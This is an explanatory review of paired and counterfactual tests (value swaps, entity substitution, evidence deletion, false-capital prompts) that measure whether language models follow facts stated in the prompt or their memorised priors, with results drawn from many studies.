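# Paired Value Swaps and Prior Reversals: Testing Whether Language Models Follow Stated Facts or Memorised Ones

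## What a paired test changes and what it can show

A paired test asks a language model the same question twice, with one fact changed between the two versions, to find out where the model's answers come from. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. When it answers a question, it can draw on both the prompt, which is the text a user supplies, and what it retained from training. These two sources usually agree, in which case a correct answer doesn't show which one produced it, so a paired test changes a fact to make them disagree.

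Whether a model follows stated facts or memorised ones matters when the stated facts are unusual. A model that reads one patient's record but answers for the typical patient will do well on typical patients, so its accuracy on an ordinary test will look fine.

### Three spiders

In an invented example, a model is given the prompt "A spider has eight legs. How many legs do three spiders have?" If it answers 24, it may have used the eight in the prompt, or it may have ignored the first sentence and relied on what it learned about spiders in training. The paired prompt changes only "eight" to "six". A model that uses the stated fact now answers 18, while one that relies on its training answers 24 again. Any other number is a different kind of error and should be recorded separately.

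The *prior* is what a model expects before it reads the evidence in the prompt, here that spiders have eight legs. The *memorised answer*, 24, is the one the model gives from training alone. The *stated answer* is the one that follows from the facts in the prompt, which is 24 in the first version and 18 in the second. The memorised and stated answers therefore differ only in the second version. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, call a lone correct answer "ambiguous evidence" because a model with a fixed habit can give the same reply as one that registered the relevant fact.

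Suppose the model gets the second version wrong, with a number like 20. It may be bad at multiplying, and may have got the first version right only because "three spiders, 24 legs" was somewhere in its training text. A *neutral control* helps to test this explanation. It is a third version that poses the same task with material about which the model has no strong prior, such as an invented animal: "A dorvin has six legs. How many legs do three dorvins have?"

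| Spider, eight legs | Spider, six legs | Dorvin, six legs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18 | 18 | The model used the stated number |
| 24 | 24 | 18 | It can multiply, but the memorised answer displaced the stated one |
| 24 | 20 | 20 | Weak arithmetic; the first answer may have come from memory |
| 24 | 18 | 20 | The invented word itself caused trouble |

The last row is a real possibility. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) used chains of statements about invented creatures, such as vumpuses and numpuses, to test logic without help from general knowledge. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) reported results on a modified set of such problems for Llama-2-7B, a small model without an extended-reasoning mode. The model got 52.5% right with statements that contradicted the real world and only 35.9% with made-up words, where a problem counted as right only if every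 intermediate step was also right. Strange words can therefore lower accuracy more than false facts do. To guard against this, an experimenter can add a second control in ordinary words that carry no fixed number, such as a box that holds six pencils. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) did roughly this by replacing the subjects of its sentences so that knowledge of the world could not point to the right completion.

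A paired test also requires checking that the model had memorised an answer. This can be done by removing the first sentence and asking only how many legs three spiders have. The reply is the *closed-book answer*, which a model gives when no supporting text is supplied. If it is 24, the pair is a fair test of prior against prompt. If the model cannot answer, there is no prior to overcome, and success on the six-legged version means much less. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, define known facts in this way, as those behind questions a model can answer correctly without context. An earlier paper with the same main title as the 2023 one, *Counterfactual reasoning* (2022), also measured the strength of the prior by comparing the log-probabilities that a model gave to the true and false completions with no guiding context.

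### What to call the edits, and where they come from

A *value swap* replaces one stated fact, such as a number or a name, and leaves the rest of the question unchanged. A *prior reversal* makes the usually correct answer wrong and its opposite, or a plainer answer, right. For example, the answer to "A spider has eight legs and an ant has six. Does the spider have more legs than the ant?" is yes. Changing "eight" to "four" makes the answer no. This edit is both a value swap and a prior reversal, because the first term describes what the experimenter changed and the second describes the effect on the answer. Some prior reversals don't involve a value swap. For instance, deleting the catch from a well-known riddle makes the obvious answer correct.

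Both names are descriptions rather than established terms, so searching for them will not turn up much. Researchers use *entity substitution* for replacing a name in a passage, *counterfactual tasks* for tasks whose premises or rules differ from the real ones, and *knowledge conflicts* for disagreements between prompt and memory. Shaier and colleagues rank entity substitution as the most popular method for creating such conflicts. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) illustrates a knowledge conflict by placing the sentence "The capital of France is London" before a factual question. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also applies the term to contradictions between several supplied texts and to inconsistencies within what a model has memorised. Paired tests like the spider one concern only conflicts between prompt and memory.

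The method in its present form dates from about 2020 and was first used to address a different problem. Classifiers of the time scored well on standard test sets by exploiting accidental regularities in how people had written the examples. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to rewrite film reviews so that a negative verdict became positive or the reverse, with no unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, not far above chance. The same kind of network trained on the rewritten reviews classified 89.1% of those correctly but only 62.5% of the originals, so the rewritten reviews were not just harder. Each network had learned to rely on words that happened to go with a verdict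 in its own training set, such as mentions of genre. BERT, a larger pretrained model, was less affected on the reviews.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a general method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts take an item from an existing test and make small edits that usually change the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model gets credit only if it answers all of them correctly. The researchers did this for ten test sets. On DROP, which asks for simple reasoning over the numbers in a paragraph, a system called MTMSN, at or near the state of the art, dropped from 79.9 to 54.2 on the edited questions, and it answered every question correctly in only 39.0% of the contrast sets. It scored higher on edits that added a reasoning step (67.5) than on edits that only changed the order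 of events (47.3), which is evidence that the drop was not simply due to harder questions. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the ten test sets, and their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points, far less than the models' did.

A contrast set with two members is a *minimal pair*, meaning two versions of a question that differ only in the fact under test. Gardner and colleagues trace the term to linguistics, where it denotes two words that differ by a single sound. Minimal pairs are hard to write. Li and colleagues required that the two versions differ by at most two words in length and share at least 80% of their characters by a similarity measure. When they audited 100 pairs from a looser benchmark they had also built, only four met this standard. In the other 96, a changed answer might be partly due to the changed wording.

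The spider example differs from these early tests because a six-legged spider contradicts something a model has read many times. A film can be good or bad, so a rewritten review contradicts no such fact, and the edit reveals only a habit the model learned from one particular training set. The 2020 results are therefore good evidence that single-question scores can mislead, but they do not measure how firmly a modern model keeps to a memorised fact.

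### Scoring the pair

*Pair accuracy* is the share of pairs in which a model answers both versions correctly. Suppose a test has 100 pairs like the yes-or-no question about the spider and the ant, each with one "yes" and one "no" as the right answers. A model that always says "yes" gets 100 of the 200 questions right, or 50%, but no pairs. A model that guesses at random also gets 50% of the questions right, but it gets both members of a pair right with probability ½ × ½, so it scores 25% on pairs. Pair accuracy therefore separates two models that score the same on individual questions, and it rightly puts the one with the fixed answer below chance.

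The leg-counting version doesn't offer two options to choose from, so a model that guesses at random would score near zero on both measures. A model that always says 24 still gets 50% and 0%.

Tests that combine images and text adopted the same scoring. *MME* (2023) pairs a question whose answer is "yes" with one whose answer is "no" for each image, and gives the same chance levels, 50% and 25%. *HallusionBench* (2023) reports a "question pair accuracy" that gives credit only if a model answers a question correctly for every image paired with it.

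If a model gets a share *a* of the original questions right and a share *b* of the edited ones, its pair accuracy lies between *a* + *b* − 1 and the smaller of the two shares. With 90% and 60%, for example, it lies between 50% and 60%. This range lets readers estimate pair accuracy when a study publishes only the separate scores. When pair accuracy is known, its position in the range can sometimes show how the model fails. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rescored a set of twin sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large" and the same sentence with "small". The model has to say which noun "it" refers to. RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model further trained on similar sentences, got 89.71% of single sentences and 79.41% of pairs right. Since 89.71% is the average of *a* and *b*, the lowest possible pair accuracy is 2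 × 89.71 − 100 = 79.42%, which matches the reported figure up to rounding. So practically every sentence the model got wrong had a twin it got right. With two candidate nouns, this means that in those pairs it chose the same noun both times and failed to react to the changed word.

A model can still pass a paired test by using shortcuts. Elazar and colleagues also deleted both nouns from the sentences, leaving fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and the model still got 40.35% of pairs right, where chance would give 25%. Some pairs evidently contained clues in both sentences. Gardner and colleagues write that such tests have only "negative predictive power". A failed pair shows that the model did not follow the fact in that instance, but a model that passes a pair about six-legged spiders may still fail one about seven-legged spiders.

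Keeping the individual answers also helps, because a model can fail a pair in quite different ways. It can stick to the memorised answer, apply the changed fact where it does not belong, or get both versions wrong. Li and colleagues separate the possible patterns and summarise them in a score called selectivity, which is zero for any model that always gives the same answer.

### When is 18 the right answer?

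So far 18 has counted as the correct answer for the six-legged spiders, but whether it is correct depends on what the prompt asks the model to do with the sentence about legs. Researchers have applied at least three standards.

If the prompt stipulates a fact ("Suppose that spiders have six legs"), the model should follow it, regardless of how many legs real spiders have. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the example "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" They point out that the model has to accept the changed premise and then work out what follows. A wrong answer may come from either step, and the neutral control isolates the second.

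Without the word "suppose", the correct answer is less clear. One line of research treats false statements in a question as errors the model should catch. *DecoPrompt* (2024) describes premises that models ought to debunk, and *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) says that a model asked why drinking water causes cancer should point out the problem instead of answering. By that standard, "Spiders have eight legs, so 24" is a good reply to the six-legged version when it omits "suppose". An experimenter who wants to mark that reply wrong should say in the prompt that the six is part of the puzzle. Otherwise the test may penalise a model for a sensible correction.

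Researchers disagree about what a model should do when a document may be wrong. Shaier and colleagues hold that relevant context should always take priority over memory, because training data goes out of date. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed rule can be right, and cite the search engine that in May 2024 repeated a forum joke and advised its users to put glue on pizza. In their argument, a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and π is the share of documents that are right. A system that always follows the document then averages 2π − 1, while one that always answers from memory, and whose memory is right 70% of the time, averages 0.4 regardless of π. Following the document scores higher only when π is above 0.7, so the best policy depends on how reliable the documents are, which can't be determined from any single document.

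In one experiment, the question stayed fixed and only the supplied facts changed. Llama-3.1-8B, which has no extended-reasoning mode, was given a wrong context and permission to use its own knowledge. Of the questions it answered correctly closed-book, it answered about 12% correctly and about 20% wrongly under these conditions, and abstained on the rest. Abstaining is often defensible when a document is doubtful, but it would be a failure when the fact is stipulated.

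Prompts can state which standard applies. One in *FutureBench* (2026) says that the context "may or may not be accurate" and tells the model to weigh it against its own knowledge. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models in May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same contradicting sentences under two instructions. When told to answer only from the document, the models followed the false sentence almost every time, which was correct. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, and each of those answers was an error. *Task Matters* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, that trusting the context blindly and relying only on memory can each do harm.

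Uncertain evidence should change belief by degrees. Suppose a child reports seeing a spider with six legs in the garden. The child may have miscounted, or the spider may have lost two. A reader should become somewhat less sure that this spider has eight legs, and less sure still if a second person also counts six. Pair accuracy can't capture this, because an answer of 18 or 24 doesn't show how much the model's belief changed. A test of uncertain evidence should instead measure the probability the model gives each answer before and after the report, and compare the change with the one Bayes' rule prescribes.

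## Replacing the answer in a passage

The spider prompt states the fact under test in one short sentence. An encyclopedia or newspaper passage may mention a fact several times, and an experimenter has to change every mention. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) wrote software that does this for whole question sets, described in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Much of the later work on knowledge conflicts either uses their method or reacts against it.

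The systems studied have two parts. A retriever looks up a passage likely to contain the answer, and a reader, which is a language model, answers the question from that passage. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage states that the country declared war on Germany in April 1917. The software changes "Germany" to "Taiwan" and leaves the question unchanged, so a reader that follows the passage should answer Taiwan.

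A name-recognition program first picks out the questions whose recorded answer is a person, a date, a number, an organisation or a place, and discards the rest. The software then overwrites every occurrence of the answer in the passage and records the replacement as the new correct answer. It can choose the replacement in four ways:

- *Alias substitution* uses another name for the same thing, from the public database Wikidata. No fact changes, so this works as a control.
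- *Corpus substitution* draws a random answer of the same type from the same question set.
- *Type-swap substitution* draws an answer of a different type, which usually produces nonsense.
- *Popularity substitution* draws an entity of the same type from Wikidata, within a chosen range of monthly Wikipedia page views.

Human judges rated 80 to 100 examples of each kind. They decided whether the new answer fitted grammatically. They also marked the words that answered the question, except in the type swaps. The examples below come from a passage about who guards the gates of heaven.

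| Substitution | Replacement for "Saint Peter" | Grammatical | Judges marked the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% | 91% |
| Alias | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Corpus | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Type swap | the United Nations | 16% | – |

### The memorisation ratio

Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a reader had answered correctly from the unedited passage. They then sorted its replies to the edited passages into three categories: the original answer, the substitute answer, and anything else. If *p*ₒ is the share of original answers and *p*ₛ the share of substitutes, the *memorisation ratio* is

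*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Suppose a reader sees 100 edited passages and gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times. Its ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%. A reader with counts of 2, 5 and 93 has the same ratio, although it almost never gives the answer stated in the passage. The ratio therefore means little without the number of other answers.

Multiplying the share of substitutes, *p*ₛ, by the reader's accuracy on unedited passages gives pair accuracy, the share of pairs with both versions correct. This works because *p*ₛ covers only questions the reader got right before the edit. For example, a reader with 70% accuracy on unedited passages and a *p*ₛ of 50% has a pair accuracy of 35%.

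### What the 2021 readers did

The main reader was T5, a text-generating model with no extended-reasoning mode, which the researchers trained further on Natural Questions, a large question set. On corpus substitutions, it usually gave the substitute answer no more than half the time, and it gave the original up to 20% of the time. A T5 reader trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, gave the original up to 75% of the time.

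These figures depend heavily on the reader's training data. For the Natural Questions reader, the memorisation ratio was 29.5% on the training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, but only 1.5% on new questions with new answers. One likely reason is that the selection required the reader to answer correctly with the passage present, so it included questions to which the reader had no memorised answer, which a closed-book check would have excluded.

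Larger readers had higher ratios. On training questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for the T5 version with 60 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to at least 50% for the version with 11 billion.

The ratio was high partly because the readers were trained on unreliable passages. The retriever supplied these passages, and some did not contain the answer, so the readers could reduce their errors on those only by memorising the answer. The ratio rose when the researchers trained readers on less relevant passages, and became very small when every training passage contained the answer.

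The third category was also large, and the alias control helps to explain why. This control replaces a name with another name for the same entity, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter". These edits contradict nothing, yet readers gave some third answer at least 15% of the time. The researchers also examined 40 third-category replies to corpus substitutions. Of these, 47.5% did not occur in the passage, and another 20% were the original or the substitute in a form that strict string matching rejected, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam".

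The reader kept the original answer most often after type swaps. On familiar questions, it did so at least 83% of the time when the software replaced a date or number with a name. It's hard to call that a failure, since a passage that gives an organisation where a date belongs obviously contains an error.

As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues added substituted passages to the training data, equal to about a quarter of the original set. The ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on training questions. Accuracy on *unedited* passages also improved where memory was of little use, from 32.9% to 40.0% on new questions with new answers and from 21.4% to 25.8% on NewsQA, which this reader had not trained on. These gains suggest that the reader had learned more than how to handle this kind of edit. On the training questions, accuracy on unedited passages fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, as one would expect if the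 reader had previously answered some of them from memory.

### Passages with leftover clues

Automatic edits produce many sentences that are grammatical but fit badly with the text around them. Judges of grammar would accept a sentence that puts John Wayne at the gates of heaven, for example. One of the 2021 passages reports "1000 sq metres farmers" in the United States.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that this problem had distorted the earlier results. One of their edited passages makes London the capital of the USA but leaves the Washington Monument in the same sentence. ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. That reply counts as memorisation under Longpre and colleagues' scoring, but a careful reader might infer from the monument that someone had tampered with the text.

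To get passages without leftover clues, Xie and colleagues had a language model write them from scratch:

1. They asked each model a question closed-book and had it write a paragraph of background supporting its answer.
2. They chose a conflicting answer and asked ChatGPT to write a passage supporting that one.
3. A separate classifier checked that each text really supported its answer. The researchers compared its decisions with their own on 200 examples and found 99% of them correct.
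4. They showed each model its own background paragraph and dropped the question if the model changed its answer. GPT-4 did so on 3.9% of questions about named entities, and Vicuna-33B, a smaller open model, on 16.6%.

The last step guards against mistaking a guess for a firm prior, a safeguard the 2021 selection lacked. The researchers tested eight models from 2022 and 2023, none of which had an extended-reasoning mode. They gave the models a choice between the memorised answer, the conflicting answer and "uncertain".

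The models often kept the memorised answer when given edited passages, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, but mostly gave it up when given generated ones. When the models were given two passages supporting the conflicting answer and none supporting the memorised one, the memorisation ratio on the named-entity questions was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2. The ratios were mostly higher on yes-or-no questions that needed several steps of reasoning, up to 44.9% for Vicuna-7B.

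This comparison keeps the models and questions fixed, so it is good evidence that the passage matters. But it doesn't isolate the effect of coherence, because the generated passages also give more support for the new answer. For example, one passage that moves the capital of the Kingdom of France to Néma, a town in Mauritania, names Néma twice and cites the government's website and the royal palace. An edited passage contains no such support. The models may have responded to the absence of contradictions, to the extra support, or to both.

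When GPT-4 saw one passage for each answer, its memorisation ratio on the named-entity questions rose to 65.4%. The ratio was still 50.3% when two of the three passages opposed the memorised answer. Xie and colleagues call this *confirmation bias* and found it stronger for well-known entities, where GPT-4's ratio reached about 80%.

Not every model showed the bias. ChatGPT's ratio with one passage on each side was 43.0%, so it chose the conflicting answer slightly more often than its memorised one. Part of GPT-4's bias may have come from favouring text in its own style, because GPT-4 had written the passage for its own answer and ChatGPT had written the one against it. For some models, the order of the passages had more effect than their content. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the passage for its memorised answer came first and 82.8% when it came last, while GPT-4's ratio hardly changed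 with the order.

### Real documents that correct a wrong memory

Most of these experiments try to replace a true memorised answer with a false one, but people usually supply documents because the model's own knowledge may be wrong or out of date. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, therefore looked for questions that a model got wrong without a document, then gave it a real one containing the right answer. For example, after a model answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, it received a biographical passage in which the disease was cholera.

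The experiments used six question sets and mainly three open models without extended reasoning: Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. These models kept the wrong memorised answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. Averaged over the six sets, Llama2-7B kept it in 1.6% of cases, gave the correct answer in 77.0%, and gave a different wrong answer in 21.3%. Its errors thus came from misreading the document about 13 times as often as from ignoring it.

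Kortukov and colleagues contrast their figures with the 20% and 75% from 2021 and conclude that ignored documents are not a significant practical problem. That is plausible for documents like theirs, but the two studies differ in more than how realistic the passages are. The 2021 readers had trained on the question sets, while the 2024 models answered from a prompt. The memorised answers in the 2024 study were also all wrong, and a wrong closed-book answer is often little more than a guess. A model that guessed "malaria" has no strong prior to overcome, unlike one that has read thousands of times that Paris is the capital of France.

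In the few cases where a model kept its wrong answer, that answer often appeared in the document. For example, one question was about the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The document named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. The model had answered Beyoncé without the document, and it gave the same answer with it. Depending on the question set, Llama2-7B's wrong memorised answer appeared in 5% to 28% of all documents, but in 32% to 88% of the documents for which the model kept that answer.

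This correlation could have an innocent explanation, since a document is more likely to mention a wrong answer when that answer is a tempting one. The researchers tested for it with two edits:

- They blanked out the first part of the memorised answer wherever the document contained it. On Natural Questions, Llama2-7B's retention fell from 1.4% to 0.7%, but its correct answers did not increase. It gave other wrong answers instead, so these were probably hard documents to begin with.
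- They added the memorised answer after the document, behind the words "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, retention rose from 0.4% to 12.0% and correct answers fell from 90.3% to 77.3%.

The second edit has a large effect for a single irrelevant phrase. Some of this effect may be distraction, because a model might occasionally answer with any name placed just before the question. Testing a random name in the same position would show how much of the effect comes from distraction rather than memory.

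These findings suggest that automatic name replacement can make a model look either more or less dependent on memory than it is. It leaves clues such as the Washington Monument, which point back to the memorised answer and make the model look more dependent. It also deletes every mention of the memorised answer, which can make the model look less dependent, because Kortukov and colleagues found real failures to be most likely when that answer appears in the text. An experimenter can reduce the first problem by rewriting the surrounding sentences and the second by keeping a harmless mention of the old answer. An alias control then measures how much damage the editing itself does. Single false sentences about capitals avoid most of the leftover clues but are much shorter than the documents people use. Numbers need separate treatment because they can be wrong by a little or by a lot.

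### Rewriting a leaked benchmark

Answer replacement is also useful because many public benchmarks have probably ended up in training data, so a model can score well on them without using the documents they supply. In *LASTINGBENCH*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on HotpotQA, a 2018 benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several documents. With the documents removed, GPT-4o still gave exactly the right answer to 41% of the questions. The researchers treat this as a sign of leakage, though the model could have learned many of the answers from other training text.

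One way to keep using such benchmarks is to rewrite them. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, first answers the question from the documents, and a search program uses that reasoning to find the sections the answer depends on. A language model then writes several versions of those sections that contradict the known facts, and the software puts one version back into the otherwise unchanged text. On the rewritten HotpotQA, the scores of two models from 2024 fell, GPT-4o's from 69% to 45% and DeepSeek-V3's from 72% to 42%.

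Fang and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of an advantage that came from memory, but their own comparison suggests this is only part of the explanation. They also made a version in which the rewriting model picked a random new answer and changed the evidence to match. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scored 60% on the original, 43% on the random version and 33% on the contradictory one. The memorised answer is equally useless in both altered versions, so the further ten-point fall on the contradictory version must have another cause, perhaps the implausible content or a clash with the unchanged parts of the documents.

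Some models even improved on MuSiQue, a benchmark with less sign of leakage. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rose from 23% to 33%. Some of the rewritten evidence was evidently easier to use than the original. A rewritten benchmark is a fair way to compare models on material they can't have memorised, but the drop in score after rewriting doesn't measure how much they had memorised.

### Taking the evidence away

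Two studies from 2026 delete the evidence instead of changing it. This avoids false statements and odd sentences, but it tests what a model does when the passage no longer contains the answer, whereas a swap tests which source the model follows when the passage and its memory disagree. The table shows how four imaginary readers would answer the question about the First World War.

| Reader | Passage intact | "Germany" swapped for "Taiwan" | Sentence deleted |
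|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the passage | Germany | Taiwan | Not enough information |
| Uses the passage, then memory if it has to | Germany | Taiwan | Germany |
| Uses only memory | Germany | Germany | Germany |
| Picks a likely name from whatever text is there | Germany | Taiwan | France |

The swap can't distinguish the first reader from the second, and the deletion can't distinguish the second from the third. Whether the second reader has made a mistake depends on its instructions. "Germany" is good enough for someone who just wants the answer, but a fact-checker judging a claim by a particular document should report that the document doesn't settle it.

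Deng, Cao and colleagues (September 2026) study fact-checking in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. A model reads a claim and a document with numbered sentences, decides whether the document supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't give enough information, and cites the sentences it used. The software then deletes the cited sentences and repeats the question, and does this four times. Every claim starts with enough evidence to support or refute it, so a model that uses only the document should change its answer to "not enough information" once that evidence is gone.

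The results below are for FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia. The last two columns give accuracy after deletion as a share of accuracy with the full document, so lower is better. The models were released in 2024 and 2025, and none of them reasons at length by default.

| Model | Correct with full document | Remaining after first deletion | Remaining after fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
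| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training with deletions | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the untrained fact-checkers rely more on memory than on the evidence, but the table supports a weaker claim. After the first deletion, a model may keep its verdict because another sentence in the document still supports it. The researchers note that FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence for a verdict, not all of it. The fourth deletion is the better test of memory, and by then Gemini and Qwen had almost entirely stopped giving the original verdict, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama had not.

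The two fine-tuned models are more striking because they are equally accurate with the full document but behave in opposite ways without it. Ordinary fine-tuning used only documents with the evidence present, so "not enough information" was never a correct answer in training. The 89% may therefore reflect the model having stopped using that answer as much as it reflects reliance on memory. The other method shows each training claim once with the evidence and once without, and teaches the model to abstain when the evidence is missing. This resembles the 2021 remedy of training on substituted passages, except that it deletes text instead of replacing it. The method does worse on unfamiliar material. On claims about climate change, its accuracy with the full document was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning.

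The other study, *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026), concerns search agents, which are language models that issue web searches, read the results and reason between searches. The study took hard questions from the BrowseComp benchmark, replaced the web with a fixed library of documents, and removed every document that supported the right answer. The library still contained irrelevant documents and misleading ones that looked relevant. A question counted as correct if any of four attempts succeeded.

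Six open models, among them DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, did worse with the search tool and the stripped library, which lacked the answers, than they did closed-book. Their average accuracy fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The paper presents this as evidence that agents depend on what they already know and use search mainly to confirm it. The drop by itself suggests almost the opposite. An agent that kept its memorised answers would have stayed near 26%. These agents gave up correct answers after reading documents that didn't support those answers, much like the fourth reader in the table. Xie and colleagues found something similar in 2023 with Llama2-7B. When shown a single irrelevant passage, the model gave an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time and its memorised answer only 6.3%. Since the misleading documents stayed in the library, the experiment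 can't show how much of the drop came from missing evidence and how much from misleading evidence.

The agents' search records give better support for the authors' view. More than half of the queries contained key information that first appeared in the agent's own reasoning, not in a search result. When an agent retrieved a document supporting the right answer, it used that evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

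The same paper also includes 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the preceding 90 days. No model tested could answer even 2% of these closed-book, so the questions work like a neutral control for search, with almost nothing for a model to remember. Eleven agents scored 14 to 36 percentage points lower on them than on BrowseComp. GPT-5.4 went from 72.1% to 43.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 69.3% to 41.4%. People with only a web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, which makes it unlikely that the new questions are simply harder. Results are similar on *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark from June with 800 questions that software generates from recent web pages. Even frontier models score below 50% on it with web tools and below 11% without them.

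## Contradicting a well-known fact in one sentence

A single false sentence has no surrounding passage that could reveal the edit. The usual prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The stated answer is London and the memorised answer is Warsaw. Neither answer is clearly wrong, because the prompt contains no instruction about the first sentence, so the test measures only which source a model follows. The test takes little enough compute to run on tens of thousands of combinations of country and city.

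Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, combined 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 such prompts. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models without extended reasoning. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each country and city appeared in it.

The models gave the memorised answer more often for countries that were common in the training text. They also repeated the false city less often when it was common, so they were more likely to accept Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, than Beijing. Among models of at most 2.8 billion parameters, larger ones gave more memorised answers overall, starting with the best-known countries.

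### The same test on 31 models

In September 2026, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the experiment in *Memory vs. Context?* on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models included Pythia, GPT-2 and two newer families, Qwen3 and Ministral-3. They used 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries and added five other kinds of fact from ParaConflict, a dataset Li, Chen and Tong introduced in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025). Each model could write at most ten tokens (words or parts of words), so the models built for extended reasoning had no room to reason at length.

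| Fact | Prompts | Memorised answers, average of 31 models | Rank correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official language of a country | 193 | 58% | +0.43 |
| Capital of a country | 47,299 | 30% | +0.48 |
| Sport of an athlete | 532 | 22% | +0.80 |
| Author of a book | 500 | 18% | +0.81 |
| Headquarters of a company | 500 | 7% | +0.77 |
| Founder of a company | 203 | 7% | +0.81 |

A rank correlation is +1 if the order of the models by size matches their order by number of memorised answers, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. All six correlations are positive, which supports the 2023 claim about size.

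The pattern is less regular within a model family. On capitals, Pythia's share of memorised answers rose from about 3% in the smallest model to 64% at 2.8 billion parameters, then fell to 34% at 6.9 billion and was 44% at 12 billion. The 2023 experiment tested no Pythia model larger than 2.8 billion, so it showed only the rise. Among the Qwen3 models marketed as assistants, the correlation for capitals was only +0.14.

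### Facts a model never learned

To check which facts each model had memorised, Fouilhé and colleagues had it complete sentences such as "The capital of Poland is" with no false sentence before them. Across all six kinds of fact, the smallest Pythia model completed 13% correctly and the largest 53%. For book authors, recall was 0% in every GPT-2 model and in every Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters. Those models almost never gave a memorised author when the prompt contradicted one, but this is not evidence that they follow the prompt, because they failed to recall the authors even without a contradiction. Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of them.

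In the table, the correlation with model size is weakest for capitals and languages, which most of the models know, and much stronger for facts like book authors, which the small models don't know. So part of the size effect is probably just that larger models know more. The researchers report recall alongside the main results, but they didn't drop the facts that each model failed to recall, so their correlations reflect both whether a model knows a fact and whether it prefers that fact to the stated one.

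Dividing a model's accuracy with a false sentence by its accuracy without one roughly corrects for facts it hadn't memorised. Li, Chen and Tong published both rates for Gemma-2B, a small Google model without extended reasoning. It named 94.1% of capitals correctly with no false sentence and 15.1% with one, so it still gave the right answer for about 16% of the capitals it had memorised. For company headquarters, the figures were 64.2% and 0.7%, or about 1% after the correction. The two kinds of fact still differ a lot, perhaps because a model can memorise a company's headquarters well enough to name the city, but too weakly to do so when the prompt contradicts it.

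Even a study that sets out to check recall can include facts that a model doesn't complete correctly. Ortu and colleagues, in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), said they used only facts that each model completed correctly. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, tested the published prompts and found that GPT-2 small ranked the right answer first for only 5,179 of 10,000, and Pythia-6.9B for 9,137.

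### Post-training and frequency

After training a model to continue text, developers give it *post-training*, which turns it into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after this step. On capitals, post-training lowered the share of memorised answers by an average of 10.0 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 13.8 points in the Reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but raised it by 41.4 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

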